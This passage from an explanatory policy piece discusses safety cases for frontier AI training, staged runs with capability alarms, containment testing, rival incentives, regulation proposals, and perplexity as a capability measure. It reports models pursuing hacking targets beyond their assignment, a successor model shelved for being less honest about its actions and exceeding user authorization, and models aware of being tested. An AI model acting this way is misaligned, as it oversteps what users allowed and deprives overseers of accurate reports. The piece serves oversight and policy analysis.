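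Good results from one model may not carry over to the next. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol, though it cautioned that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. Within a month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more often went beyond what users had authorized. A safety case that relied on GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour would have been misleading about its successor.

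The developer can reduce this uncertainty by dividing a run into stages. Suppose Heron scores 50 on the hacking test, and the company has set its alarm at 64. Small trial runs suggest that the full run will add 8 points, but the true gain could be twice that:

| Decision | Score if gains are twice the forecast | Can the company justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the full run with no test along the way | 50 + 16 = 66 | No, the score could pass the alarm |
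| Run the first half, then test | 50 + 8 = 58 | Yes |
| Run the second half after measuring 54 at the midpoint | 54 + 8 = 62 | Yes |

This assumes that ability rises steadily during the run. If it can jump, the company needs shorter stages or a wider margin. A sandbox that held the model at the start of the run may also fail to hold a more capable version at the end. OpenAI's guidelines sensibly recommend repeatedly using checkpoints from the run to try to break containment.

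The case also depends on software the developer does not control. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. A case that had assumed such software was secure would have needed revision that day, so the plan for pausing runs matters as much as the original argument.

### What if rivals don't follow?

Writing a safety case takes staff time, but a developer loses more when the case fails and it has to stop training. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic's worry that the least careful developers would set the pace applies here too.

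A developer still has some reason to act even if its rivals don't. If its agents break into another company during training, it faces lawsuits, investigations and repair costs. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, so a mandatory rule matters most for those.

OpenAI has asked for such rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree privately to slow down, but thezvi argues that companies can follow a law without that risk.

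On November 30, OpenAI went further and proposed that all leading developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build models beyond agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

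Perplexity is useful for rules about training because a developer can measure it throughout a run. But companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models both give a passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If the first company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,500, their models' perplexities are 2³, or 8, and 2², or 4. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character of an agreed text would remove this difference.

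A more serious problem is that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Reinforcement learning produces many of those gains, so Heron could become much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because the company calculated them on its own internal code. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, so for now a developer that ignored the agreed levels would face no penalty under it.
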